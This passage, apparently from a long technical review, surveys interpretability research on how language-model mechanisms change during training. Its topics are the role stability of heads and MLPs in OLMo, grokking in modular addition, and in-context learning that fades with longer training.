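|---|---|---|
| General | 95% | 93% |
| Relation-answer | 72% | 87% |
| Fact-answer | 48% | – |
| Entity | 45% | – |
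| Inactive | 96% | – |

(Entity heads were slightly less stable than fact-answer heads, but the finished model has only about a dozen of them.)

If a set of heads stays the same size and keeps a share *q* of its members, the overlap between the old and new sets is *q* / (2 − *q*), or 0.32 when *q* is 0.48. Two checkpoints only 5,000 steps apart would therefore overlap by about 0.3, compared with 0.2 for checkpoints more than a trillion tokens apart, so most of the apparent turnover shows up within a single short interval.

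Steady replacement can't produce this pattern. If half the heads left for good in every interval, fewer than one in a thousand would remain after ten intervals. The last gap is more than 50 intervals long, yet the overlap of 0.2 is well above the 0.05 or so expected for random sets of this size. The role-switch counts in Hakimi and colleagues' heatmaps are also evidence against steady replacement. Between 419 and 838 billion tokens, about 33 heads left the fact-answer role in each interval of 5,000 steps. But only 44 of the heads that held the role at the start of the last gap were out of it at the end, so many heads must have lost the role and regained it.

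The scoring rule makes this kind of switching between labels likely. The official-language relation, for example, has 14 facts. If each answer is one token long, a head in the circuit for one answer scores 1/14, or 0.07, for the relation. That is below the cutoff, so it is a fact-answer head. If it also enters the circuit for a second answer, it scores 0.14 and becomes a relation-answer head. If it instead leaves its only circuit, it becomes inactive. A head is in a circuit only if its contribution passes a separate cutoff, so a tiny change in a borderline contribution can change the label. Nearly all the heads that left the fact-answer role did move to one of these two labels.

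The flicker may still be more than noise. The learning rate was still high at these checkpoints, so a head might really help produce "Ottawa" at one of them and not at the next. Measuring the noise floor described in the first section would separate the two explanations. The researchers could score the finished model twice, with the same facts reworded, and see whether the two sets of fact-answer heads overlap by much more than 0.3.

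The paper does not have this control, although its authors had written ten templates for each relation and used only the best one. They did check that other cutoffs within a reasonable range gave the same overall trends, but that doesn't measure the noise at any one cutoff. (Rewording has a drawback too, since a model may really use different heads for different templates, as Wu and colleagues found for other tasks. Ablating the heads that lost the label, as Xu did with induction heads, would help to settle the matter.)

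### Are the MLPs more stable?

Hakimi and colleagues describe the MLPs as a possible steady backbone, in contrast to the heads, which change roles more readily. Most MLPs were general early in training. At around 150 billion tokens, as accuracy passed 80%, many of them moved to the relation-answer role. This is the paper's clearest case of components being reused once the answers were reliable. After that, MLPs switched between these two roles and almost never took a narrower one.

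These results hardly show that MLPs are more stable than heads. General heads kept their role slightly more often than general MLPs did. Between 838 billion tokens and the end of training, 13 of the 32 MLPs (41%) changed role, compared with 195 of the 1,024 heads (19%), though most heads are inactive and stay that way, which lowers their overall rate of change. MLPs do mostly avoid the narrow roles, where switching back and forth is most common. The researchers warn that the high cutoff may exaggerate how general the MLPs are, and that a unit made of so many neurons will tend to look general whatever its neurons do.

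Research on how models store facts suggests nearly the opposite division. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on biographies of invented people and tested them on unseen wordings. When they fine-tuned a model on new people, it lost much of its knowledge of the original ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The attention patterns barely changed, so the researchers concluded that the new facts had corrupted the memories in the MLPs. They also reproduced the main effects in a small MLP with no attention.

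Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) test this more directly in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*. They trained one-layer transformers to memorize random 100-bit strings, then replaced all the strings with new ones halfway through training. By the end, the models had forgotten the first set. But when the researchers restored the old MLP weights and kept the new attention weights, accuracy on the first set rose above chance without retraining. The old MLP weights had stored the first strings, and the later attention heads could still partly retrieve them.

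These results are compatible with the OLMo study, because they concern what an MLP stores, while the OLMo study concerns how often it contributes. An MLP could replace every fact it stores and still be in the circuit for nine tokens out of ten. Both experiments used small models and switched abruptly to new data, so they probably show more overwriting than ordinary pretraining causes.

Heads may also stabilize more than the OLMo figures suggest. In *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining four models, including GPT-2 Small, on facts about fictional people and mapped the circuits with EAP-IG. At first, heads that extract the requested fact appeared in the middle and later layers. After a turning point, the proportions of the different kinds of head leveled off, and further improvement came mainly from the lower layers. However, individual heads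 can swap roles without changing these proportions. Overlap with the final circuit rose steadily, as one would expect as checkpoints approach the end of training.

The turning point matters for anyone working with an early checkpoint. Ou and colleagues took the layout of the GPT-2 Small circuit at several points in training and tested each layout throughout training. Layouts from after the turning point ended up performing 54% better on average than layouts from before it. Zucchet and colleagues found something similar when they trained new models with attention patterns from checkpoints of an earlier run. Patterns from late checkpoints made learning much faster, but those from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than the patterns of an untrained model.

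### Finding or editing a fact

Someone who wants to change a fact in the finished OLMo-7B could use an analysis of the checkpoint at 838 billion tokens to find most of the general heads, since 189 of the 233 in the finished model already had that role. The same analysis would be a poor guide to the heads for one particular fact. Even if the low overlap is mostly noise, a list of heads that changes with the measurement is no use for choosing what to edit.

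A model may gain or lose the fact itself during training. *LMEnt* (2025) found that models forget some facts between pretraining checkpoints even when the training data mention them more than a thousand times. The loss curve may not show this forgetting. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), a one-billion-parameter Llama model's recall of new facts peaked after three to five passes through the documents and then collapsed, while its predictions of the text kept improving or held steady.

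The layer involved is also uncertain. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) tracked OLMo-2-7B from 5 billion to 3.9 trillion tokens and found that the profile across layers settled only late in training, though it studied facts stated in the prompt rather than facts stored in the weights. A fully trained model from another family is not a safe substitute. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) blocked parts of various models and found that recall depended mainly on early MLPs in most GPT models and on early attention layers in most Qwen models. Two Llama models of different sizes also differed in this way.

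The end of pretraining is a much better place to look. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after post-training by copying activity from true statements into false ones. The maps of which layers and token positions mattered had correlations of about 0.98 or higher. The researchers had set the weaker half of the scale to zero, which makes high correlations easier to get, and the maps do not identify individual heads. But activity copied from the pretrained model into the post-trained one almost always worked, which is good evidence that the later model can still use the earlier representations. (Copying in the other direction often failed.)

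None of these studies edited a fact at an early checkpoint and then looked for the edit at the end of pretraining. Later training on other facts would probably weaken an edit, as it did the invented biographies, but might not erase it completely. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers wrote a series of facts into a model. Even when the model answered an early one wrongly after twenty later writes, the original fact was still detectable in the probabilities it gave to possible answers. Facts that an edit is supposed to remove can also persist. The paper cites work in which masking less than 10% of the edited weights reversed more than 70% of edits made with ROME and MEMIT, two standard editing methods.

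## Modular addition, where generalization comes long after memorization

None of the studies so far described a finished mechanism completely, so it was hard to say exactly how far an early checkpoint was from it. Researchers have come much closer to a complete description for a small transformer that does modular addition. During a long stage of its training, almost any test of its behavior would be misleading.

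In modular addition, sums wrap around when they reach a limit called the modulus, so on a 12-hour clock 9 + 5 = 2. Small networks trained on this task often fit their training examples quickly, fail on new ones for thousands of steps, and then start getting nearly all of them right. Power and colleagues first reported this delayed generalization, known as grokking, in 2022.

### The experiment

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a one-layer transformer trained to add modulo 113. The training set contained 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and the test set contained the rest. Training lasted 40,000 epochs, each a single step on the whole training set. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000, when it rose to nearly 100%.

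The delay depends on weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so favors solutions that work with small weights. Nanda and colleagues suggest that memorizing a larger training set takes larger weights, while a general rule can use the same weights however many examples it covers. Without weight decay or some other restraint on the weights, the model memorized and never generalized.

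Whether the model groks also depends on how much data it trains on. It grokked when it trained on 30 to 50% of the pairs. With 60% or more it generalized immediately, and with 10 or 20% it still hadn't generalized after 40,000 epochs.

### The finished algorithm

The trained model places each number on a circle and adds by rotating. It does this at several frequencies *k*, where *k* is how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind around the circle. With *w* = 2π*k*/113, the steps are:

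1. The model turns the inputs *a* and *b* into cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*), cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*).
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these into functions of the sum:
 cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)
 sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)
3. For every possible answer *c*, the output weights compute
 cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)
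 and add up the results for all the frequencies. The answer with the largest total wins.

The last cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when *a* + *b* − *c* is a multiple of 113, that is, when *c* is the right answer.

If *a* = 50 and *b* = 80, the sum is 130, so the right answer is 130 − 113 = 17. At frequency 14, 50 lies at 70.1° on the circle and 80 lies at 328.1°. The angles add up to 398.2°, or 38.2° after a full turn, which is where 17 lies. But 9 lies at 41.4°, so this frequency alone barely separates 17 from 9. The other frequencies help separate them. The model in the main experiment used five frequencies, and the table shows what each contributes if all have equal weight (in the real model the weights differ somewhat).

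| Frequency | *c* = 17 (right) | *c* = 9 | *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Total | 5.00 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

No wrong answer scores higher than 2.59.

The evidence that the model works this way is unusually strong. A weighted sum of these five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the model's output scores, and replacing the scores with this sum lowers the test loss. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output clearly hurts performance, while removing everything except these five cuts the loss by 70%.

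Researchers still disagree somewhat about how best to describe the algorithm. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes it as a majority vote among neurons in two-layer networks. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) cites a proposal that both transformers and simpler networks approximate the Chinese remainder theorem. All of these accounts build on the same kind of periodic structure.

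### Restricted and excluded loss

Knowing the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could go back through the run and measure how much the model used them. They defined two measures:

- **Restricted loss** is the loss when the output keeps only the waves in *a* + *b* at the five key frequencies, plus a constant. It falls as the general algorithm improves.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training data when the output loses those waves and keeps everything else. A model that has memorized its examples can do without the waves, so its excluded loss is low. It rises as the model comes to depend on the general algorithm.

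The two measures divide the run into three phases, after which the model is stable.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | low | high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

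The general algorithm therefore forms well before test accuracy jumps. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to the memorized solution, which adds noise that overwhelms the general one on new pairs. During cleanup, weight decay removes the memorized solution, which is no longer needed.

### What each checkpoint would suggest

At epoch 1,400, an analyst would find perfect training accuracy, poor test accuracy and no use of the five frequencies, and could reasonably conclude that the model is behaving like a lookup table at that point. That description gives no information about the algorithm the model later learns.

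The weights may already contain more than can be seen in the network's behavior. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained a simpler network, with one hidden layer and no attention, to add modulo 97. When it first reached 99% training accuracy, it got 0% of new pairs right. Swaroop then replaced each neuron's weights with perfect waves, keeping only the strongest frequency and the positions of the peaks. The rebuilt network got 74 to 85% of new pairs right, depending on the shape of the waves. The same procedure on random weights gave about 1%, so the information came from the trained network.

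But an analyst who found this structure early could not have concluded from it that the network was about to generalize. Swaroop also trained networks on data with 30% of the labels wrong. These networks ended at 0.4% accuracy on new pairs, yet rebuilding them with clean waves raised their accuracy to 96%. The procedure also requires knowing what the finished algorithm looks like.

At epoch 5,000, for example, the training and test losses would look much as they did at epoch 1,400, but the model would now contain both a memorizing mechanism and a generalizing one. Ablating the frequencies that the generalizing mechanism uses would raise the training loss, while ablating everything else would improve the model's performance on new pairs. An analyst who saw only one of these results could overlook one of the mechanisms.

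*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a related overlap in transformers that answer questions by combining two facts. On questions like those in training, models used the same path through the network whether or not they had grokked. The paper concludes that grokking brings memorized facts into a path that already exists, so an early analysis could be right about the path and still overestimate what the model can do with it.

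The analyst would find the general algorithm more or less alone only after cleanup. (The agreement circuit in Pythia also shrank after the model had learned the skill, though nobody has shown that the lost part was a memorized solution.) Even the state after cleanup may not be permanent. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) trained a one-layer transformer of similar size on modular addition and found that the model lost its ability to generalize with still longer training.

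### The limits of early warning

Restricted loss starts to fall thousands of epochs before test accuracy jumps, but it could not have been used as an early warning during training. Nanda and colleagues chose the five frequencies by studying the finished model, so someone who had only the checkpoint at epoch 1,400 could not have computed either measure.

A finished model from another run would help only partly. The four other seeds also learned the rotation algorithm, but with different frequencies (one used 2, 9, 19 and 31). All five runs had finished memorizing by about epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times. Nanda and colleagues mention a version of excluded loss that handles the differing frequencies by testing all 56 possible ones and taking the largest effect. It still requires knowing that the solution consists of waves, and it works only for this task. Even closely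 related tasks can need other measures. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that one measure of wave structure tracks progress well for modular addition and a different one for multiplication.

Nanda and colleagues say they have no way to predict when the transition will happen, so the claim in the Bau Lab's course notes that the measures can predict grokking 2,000 epochs early is overstated. According to Barez and colleagues, in nearly all demonstrations of early warning across the field, researchers worked out the mechanism after training and then looked for its beginnings in saved checkpoints.

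Some newer signals don't require knowing the algorithm. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) tracks the curvature of the loss around the path the weights take during training. In modular arithmetic, this curvature began to rise 600 to 1,600 steps before the model generalized. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) reports that a geometric measure of a model's outputs also changes before accuracy on new examples does. A researcher could use such signals to decide to keep training, but not to predict which algorithm the model will learn.

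### Looking for grokking in pretraining

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for grokking in OLMoE, the mixture-of-experts language model, using ten checkpoints and texts from mathematics, code, common sense and a scientific specialty. They counted a text as memorized once its loss was low and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalization, they briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and tested it on benchmarks.

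They found what they call local grokking, in which the model's loss stabilized at different times for different groups of texts, and accuracy on related benchmark questions rose later. The delay was longer for groups that the model memorized later. They did not find the pattern from modular addition, in which a model memorizes nearly everything and later generalizes all at once.

OLMoE's internal routing also kept changing after the loss on a text had settled. Li and colleagues listed the subnetworks that each text passed through, layer by layer, and counted the edits needed to turn one text's list into another's. The lists first grew apart and then became more alike, mostly in the early layers. This can be consistent with the finding that OLMoE's router settles early in pretraining, because the lists rank subnetworks by how heavily a text uses them. A change in order therefore counts as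 an edit even if the text still uses the same subnetworks.

The difference between lists had a correlation of −0.93 to −0.98 with benchmark accuracy, so accuracy was higher when the lists were more alike. However, Li and colleagues used only checkpoints from after accuracy had begun its steady rise, and their rank correlations are consistent with only four to six checkpoints per area. With so few points, almost any two quantities that change steadily will be strongly correlated.

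The evidence for delayed jumps has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues grouped benchmark questions by when the model began to answer them correctly and consistently. Accuracy on each group will therefore rise at about that time, whatever is happening inside the model. The delay relative to the matched training texts is more informative, but Li and colleagues matched texts to questions by similarity of meaning. This does not show that the model learned to answer the questions from those texts.

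In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) also object that the fine-tuning makes it unclear whether the gains came from pretraining alone, and that the OLMoE study defined grokking through training loss without holding out examples for validation.

Their own study avoids both problems, though on a much smaller scale. They trained models with 35 to 130 million parameters for 2,000 steps and tested them on BLiMP, the grammar benchmark. They split the sentence pairs by whether the important phrase, such as "this sketch", appeared word for word in the training text. For five kinds of grammar, accuracy first reached 80% on pairs with a phrase from the training text, then reached it on the other pairs 100 to 900 steps later. In most runs, this lag was longer than the lag from random splits of the same sizes.

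This shows that familiar phrases help early in training, but it falls well short of grokking, because the model never fitted one group perfectly while staying at chance on the other for most of the run. Muckatira and colleagues point out that the model could have learned the same rule from other sentences. Phrases that appear in the training text also tend to contain more common words, and the random splits control for group size but not for word frequency. A phrase also counted as familiar if it appeared anywhere in the 2,000 steps, even if that was after the model had learned to judge it correctly.

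### Why repeated data matters

The strongest reason not to extend the modular addition result to pretraining comes from Nanda and colleagues' own experiments. They trained a small transformer to add five-digit numbers. The model grokked when it saw the same 700 examples over and over, but when every step used new random examples, training and test loss fell together, without grokking. They got the same contrast when they trained a model to continue repeated sequences. With new data, the skill still appeared abruptly as induction heads formed, but without memorization first. A sudden improvement in a language model is therefore not evidence that it had been memorizing before.

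Most pretraining is much closer to the version with new data. When a model sees each text only once, its training loss is measured on text it hasn't trained on yet, so memorizing earlier text helps only where that text comes up again. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this changes what "memorized" means in their study. OLMoE's loss on a text can settle before the model has seen it, which they note earlier research might have called generalization.

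Grokking can be unreliable even when training data is repeated. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found that the range of model sizes that consistently grok narrows as the modulus grows. At moduli of 193, 197 and 199, no size tested showed a delay in all ten runs. In *Too Big to Think* (2025), a transformer reached about 98% accuracy on the kinds of addition and subtraction it had trained on but stayed at 0% on a held-out combination of numbers, even after prolonged training. A researcher who finds memorization at an early checkpoint therefore can't assume that more training will replace it with a general algorithm.

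The comparison makes more sense when a language model sees the same examples many times, as in fine-tuning on a small dataset for many epochs. Even then, researchers would have to test the model on held-out examples to show that it first memorizes and then generalizes.

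## In-context learning that disappears with longer training

On some tasks, a transformer learns to use the examples in its prompt, then gradually stops with more training. This reverses the order usually seen in transformers that learn modular addition, which memorize first and find a general rule later. Researchers discovered the reversal by repeating an earlier experiment and running it up to 100 times longer. The longer run is an unusually direct test of whether a finding from a short run holds for a long one.

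A model can answer a question from its prompt or from memory. Suppose a prompt lists plants with their code numbers and then asks for the code of a fern. The model can find the fern in the list and copy its code, which is in-context learning. If ferns had the same code throughout training, the model can also recall it from its weights, which is in-weights learning. Both strategies give the right answer, so accuracy on such prompts doesn't reveal which one the model uses. Only in-context learning works when the prompt lists and asks about a plant that the model never saw in training.

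### Telling the strategies apart

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues built a task of this kind from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters, each drawn by 20 people. A training sequence has eight images, each followed by a numeric label, and then a query image whose label the model has to predict. Each character keeps the same label throughout training. In "bursty" sequences, the query's character appears three times among the eight images, usually drawn by a different person than the query. A second character also appears three times, so the model can't succeed by giving the most common label.

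Two tests separate the strategies:

| Test | What the prompt contains | How the model can succeed | Accuracy by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context | Two characters, four drawings of each, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random | Match the query to the drawings | 1 in 2 |
| In-weights | Eight other characters with their usual labels | Remember the query's label | usually 1 in 1,600 |

Models became good at the in-context test only when the training data were bursty and contained many characters. With less bursty data, some models improved at first and then declined. The decline was easy to explain, because part of their training data had no matching example in the prompt and the models could answer those items only from memory. With the burstiest data, in-context learning showed no sign of fading in the 500,000 steps of training.

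### A hundred times more training

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained the same 12-layer model for up to 50 million steps. Every sequence contained three matching examples, so in-context learning was enough to solve the task. In-context accuracy kept rising past the point where the earlier runs had stopped, then declined while in-weights accuracy slowly rose. The training loss fell throughout, so anyone tracking only the loss would have missed the decline.

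Training almost never repeated a sequence, since 50 million steps cover about 1.6 billion of the more than 10²⁷ possible sequences. But there were only 32,000 drawings, and each was the query about 50,000 times, so the model had plenty of opportunity to memorize their labels.

The decline appears earlier on some tests than on others. In some shorter runs, Singh and colleagues also swapped the usual labels of two characters in the prompt, so the answer based on the prompt differed from the one based on memory. With 12,800 characters (made by rotating and flipping the originals), this test showed a decline when the ordinary in-context test did not. A model can therefore pass the ordinary test after it has begun to rely more on memory.

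Making the model deeper did not prevent the decline, and an 18-layer model peaked lower than the 12-layer one. Wider models, which have more room for information at each position, peaked higher and declined more slowly. When the researchers trained models on tasks that only one strategy could solve, extra width consistently helped in-weights learning but not in-context learning. They concluded that width probably makes the strategies compete less for space.

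The most effective remedy was L2 regularization, a penalty on large weights similar to weight decay. A moderate amount stopped the decline for as long as the researchers trained the models, though the models then memorized little. Too much regularization brought the decline back. Penalizing only the MLPs or only the image-processing layers helped, as expected if those layers store the memorized labels, but penalizing only the attention weights didn't.

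### The strategy that replaces it

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues reproduced the decline in a two-layer transformer without MLPs. Each prompt had two labeled images and a query.

The finished model still depended on its prompt. When the right label was missing from the prompt, the model predicted that label only 0.08% of the time. When the right label was there but next to the wrong image, the model chose it over the other label 98.7% of the time. So the model had learned to pick from the labels in the prompt using what it had memorized. The researchers call this hybrid of the two strategies context-constrained in-weights learning.

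| | In-context learning | Hybrid strategy |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer heads | At each label, attend to the image just before it | At each label, attend to the label itself |
| Second-layer heads | Find the label whose image resembles the query, and copy it | Find the label that went with the query in training, and copy it |

The left column is the induction mechanism. To find out which layer was responsible for the change, the researchers combined weights from different checkpoints. Once the second layer had formed, replacing it with its final version barely changed the model's behavior at any checkpoint. But when they kept the first layer from one checkpoint and took the rest from later ones, the model behaved as it had at the earlier checkpoint. The change therefore happened in the first layer.

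In the two-layer model, the second-layer heads keep doing nearly the same computation, but the algorithm changes because their input changes. The opposite happened in the Pythia circuits, where new heads took over a function and the algorithm stayed the same. A researcher who had correctly identified the second-layer heads as induction heads would find them still copying labels at the end of training, even though the model could no longer learn a new label from its prompt.

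### Competition and cooperation

The shared second layer also helps explain why the model learns a strategy it later drops. When Singh and colleagues (2025) changed the labels from one sequence to the next, so that only in-context learning could work, a new model struggled to learn the task. It learned quickly if they gave it the second-layer weights from the end of the ordinary run.

Those weights might have helped only because that model had once used in-context learning. The researchers therefore repeated the test with weights from a run in which only the hybrid strategy could work. Weights saved about 10 to 32 million sequences into that run also made in-context learning possible, but earlier and later weights did not. In-context learning seems to form early because it can use parts the model is already developing for the hybrid. If the hybrid was complete before the model saw ordinary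 training data, in-context learning never appeared.

The strategies compete in the first layer because the more a head attends to the label itself, the less it can attend to the image before it. The hybrid probably gains the advantage because its match is easier. It matches a label, which is always the same, while in-context learning has to match the query to a different drawing of the same character.

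The researchers put these ideas into a small mathematical model, in which *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are lists of numbers that training has to learn:

loss = (E(*a*, *b*, *c*) + μ) × E(*d*, *b*, *c*) + α × |*a*|² × |*d*|²

E measures how far the three lists are from their targets. Lists *b* and *c* represent the shared second layer, *a* represents the first-layer part of in-context learning, and *d* represents the first-layer part of the hybrid. The constant μ is a small lasting disadvantage for in-context learning, and the last term penalizes having both *a* and *d*. Because *d* is longer than *a* (160 numbers versus 20), it takes longer to learn. In simulations, *a* forms first and then shrinks back to zero as *d* forms. If μ is 0, *a* usually forms and stays.

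This model assumes that the hybrid is slower to learn but slightly better, so it can't show that this is true of transformers. But it led the researchers to an experiment. If the handicap comes from variation in the drawings, removing that variation should make in-context learning last. When they made the matching image in the prompt identical to the query, in-context learning persisted in the two-layer model and showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer model like those from 2023.

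### When memory becomes more accurate than context

In *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024) offer a more general theory, in which a model has one predictor that uses memory, another that uses the prompt, and a gate that learns which is more accurate for each input. (Bryan Chan led this study, and Stephanie Chan led the one from 2022.)

The memory predictor's error shrinks roughly as log(*N*)/*N*, where *N* is the number of times the model has seen the item in training. Seeing an item 10,000 times instead of 100 reduces the error about 50-fold. The prompt predictor's error stays above zero if the prompt contains irrelevant examples, because attention always gives them a little weight. In one version of the theory, with two labels and eight examples, a single irrelevant example keeps the loss above about 0.02. The memory predictor therefore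 eventually becomes more accurate than the prompt predictor, and this happens sooner for common items than for rare ones.

Experiments with small transformers were mostly consistent with this. In-context learning faded first for common classes, so for a while the models used memory for common classes and the prompt for rare ones. In-context learning lasted when added noise in the inputs made memorization unreliable.

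There were two exceptions. On very noisy Omniglot images, the transformer stopped using the prompt even though a model trained to rely on memory never became more accurate than one trained to use the prompt. On an artificial task that both strategies could solve perfectly, in-context learning lasted for millions of steps. Bryan Chan and colleagues present this as contradicting the 2023 result, but the contradiction is weak because the prompt contained only one example, always with the right label, so the model could copy that label without matching anything.

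Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the order of the strategies by their complexity. In one of their tasks, the prompt is a series of colored balls from an urn, and the model predicts the next ball. A memorizing model works out which of the training urns the balls came from. A generalizing model estimates the mix of colors from the balls so far, which works for any urn. The balance between the two strategies is:

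log(odds of memorizing) = γ × *N*^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔK

Here *N* is the length of training, ΔL is how much lower the memorizing strategy's loss is on the training urns, and ΔK is how much more complex that strategy is. The constants α and γ, and a third constant inside ΔK, come from fitting the formula to trained models. At first the complexity term dominates, so the model generalizes. As *N* grows, the lower loss of memorization matters more. With only these three constants, the theory closely predicted the outputs of transformers throughout training, on this task and two others.

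Setting the formula to zero gives the time at which memorization takes over. More urns make the memorizing strategy more complex and reduce its advantage, so this time grows faster than the number of urns. With enough urns, both strategies give nearly the same predictions, and the model may never switch to memorizing.

The same study found that wider MLPs led to more memorization, while Singh and colleagues (2023) found that wider models kept in-context learning for longer. These results may be compatible because they concern different kinds of width. A wider MLP can store more associations, while a wider shared channel reduces interference between the two strategies.

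*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) attributes the decline to underfitting. In its account, the general solution is approximately a simplified version of the memorizing one, so a model learning to memorize passes through something close to the general solution on the way. If so, some of the mechanisms researchers find in partially trained models work only because training is incomplete.

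### Data that make the ability last

The number of different items in the training data affects in-context learning more than the total amount of data. Singh and colleagues (2023) compared two sets of 256,000 images, one with 12,800 characters drawn 20 times each and one with 1,600 drawn 160 times. In-context learning peaked higher and declined more slowly with more characters, perhaps because the model saw each one less often.

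Item frequency also affects in-context learning. In natural language, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1/rank, so a few words are very common and most are rare. When characters followed this pattern, in-context learning peaked much later and then declined slowly. With a steeper pattern, 1/rank², it never developed, because a few characters made up most of the data and the model could memorize them. Stephanie Chan and colleagues had found that with the language-like pattern, a model could learn common characters in its weights and still use the prompt for new ones. But they measured this between 400,000 and 500,000 steps, so their result doesn't show that the model keeps both abilities with longer training.

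A model can't replace in-context learning with memorized answers if the right answer changes from prompt to prompt. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* found the usual rise and decline of in-context learning when Omniglot labels were fixed. When the labels varied between sequences, all the model designs learned to use the prompt, differing mainly in how early and how consistently.

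All these experiments used sequences of items and labels, which are much simpler than text. As a step toward language, Singh and colleagues (2023) replaced the images with the internal representations of words from four LLaMA language models. In-context learning didn't always develop, but whenever it did, it later declined.

### Unseen words in BERT and Pythia

One form of in-context learning also disappears in models trained on ordinary text. English speakers can tell that "gluck" is a noun and "wug" is an adjective in "the gluck is wug" without knowing either word. *Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2024) tested whether BERT can do the same, using checkpoints from three of the MultiBERTs, a set of BERT models trained with different seeds.

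At each checkpoint, they trained a probe to distinguish nouns from adjectives in ordinary sentences. They then applied it to sentences like "The dog is happy", with random numbers in place of the model's representations of "dog" and "happy". The model had never seen these "words", so the probe could succeed only if the model had inferred their part of speech from the sentence. Accuracy rose sharply early in training and fell to chance by the end.

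The change was slower with real words. The researchers compared how well a middle layer, which can use the rest of the sentence, and the input layer, which contains only the word itself, captured a word's part of speech. The middle layer's advantage shrank as the input layer came to contain this information, and it shrank faster for common words. In sentences like "The happy is dog", the models increasingly treated "happy" as an adjective even though it was in a noun's position.

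The probe could partly explain the drop to chance. The researchers trained it on real words, and late in training it could learn to rely on word identity, which is useless for random words. The Pythia test is better evidence because it uses the model's own predictions. Given "All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are", the 1.4-billion-parameter model should predict Z. It became almost perfect with ordinary letters, but when a random representation replaced X, its accuracy rose early in training and then fell below chance.

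The loss is fairly narrow. Most new words consist of familiar tokens, so a language model rarely receives a completely unfamiliar representation. The exceptions are tokens that hardly occur in the training data, which some otherwise capable models can't even repeat when asked. Anand and colleagues also found that a small transformer lost the ability to handle unseen tokens but kept ordinary in-context learning with familiar ones.

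In small models, resetting the token representations to random values about every 1,000 steps preserved the ability to handle unseen tokens, which L2 regularization did not. The resets made memorizing the representations useless. Resetting only in the first part of training was enough to preserve the ability, and the models could memorize common tokens afterward.

A similar method restored the ability in the fully trained GPT-2 Large. The researchers fine-tuned it for 2,000 steps on Wikipedia text with about 10% of the tokens replaced by random representations. Accuracy on the "All X are Y" task with an unseen X rose from 2% to 92.7%, while accuracy with ordinary letters barely changed. The quick recovery suggests that much of the mechanism remained, though the model could also have learned a new one.

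### Why large language models still learn from prompts

Large language models still use examples in their prompts after training on trillions of tokens. In the Pythia models, the function vector heads behind few-shot learning kept getting stronger until the end of pretraining. In-context learning therefore does not normally disappear completely in language models, as it did in the Omniglot experiments.

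Singh and colleagues (2023) suggest that the variety and uneven word frequencies of language delay the decline. Developers also commonly use weight decay, which works much like L2 regularization. Under either explanation, in-context learning could still decline with much longer training, and the researchers warn that the risk may grow as developers train small models on more and more text.

A more basic reason may be that a new story introduces characters and events the model could not have memorized, so the prompt remains useful however long training lasts. In the Omniglot task, by contrast, the model could eventually rely on memory instead of the matching examples. If this is right, in-context learning in language models should be most fragile where the prompt contradicts something the model has seen many times.

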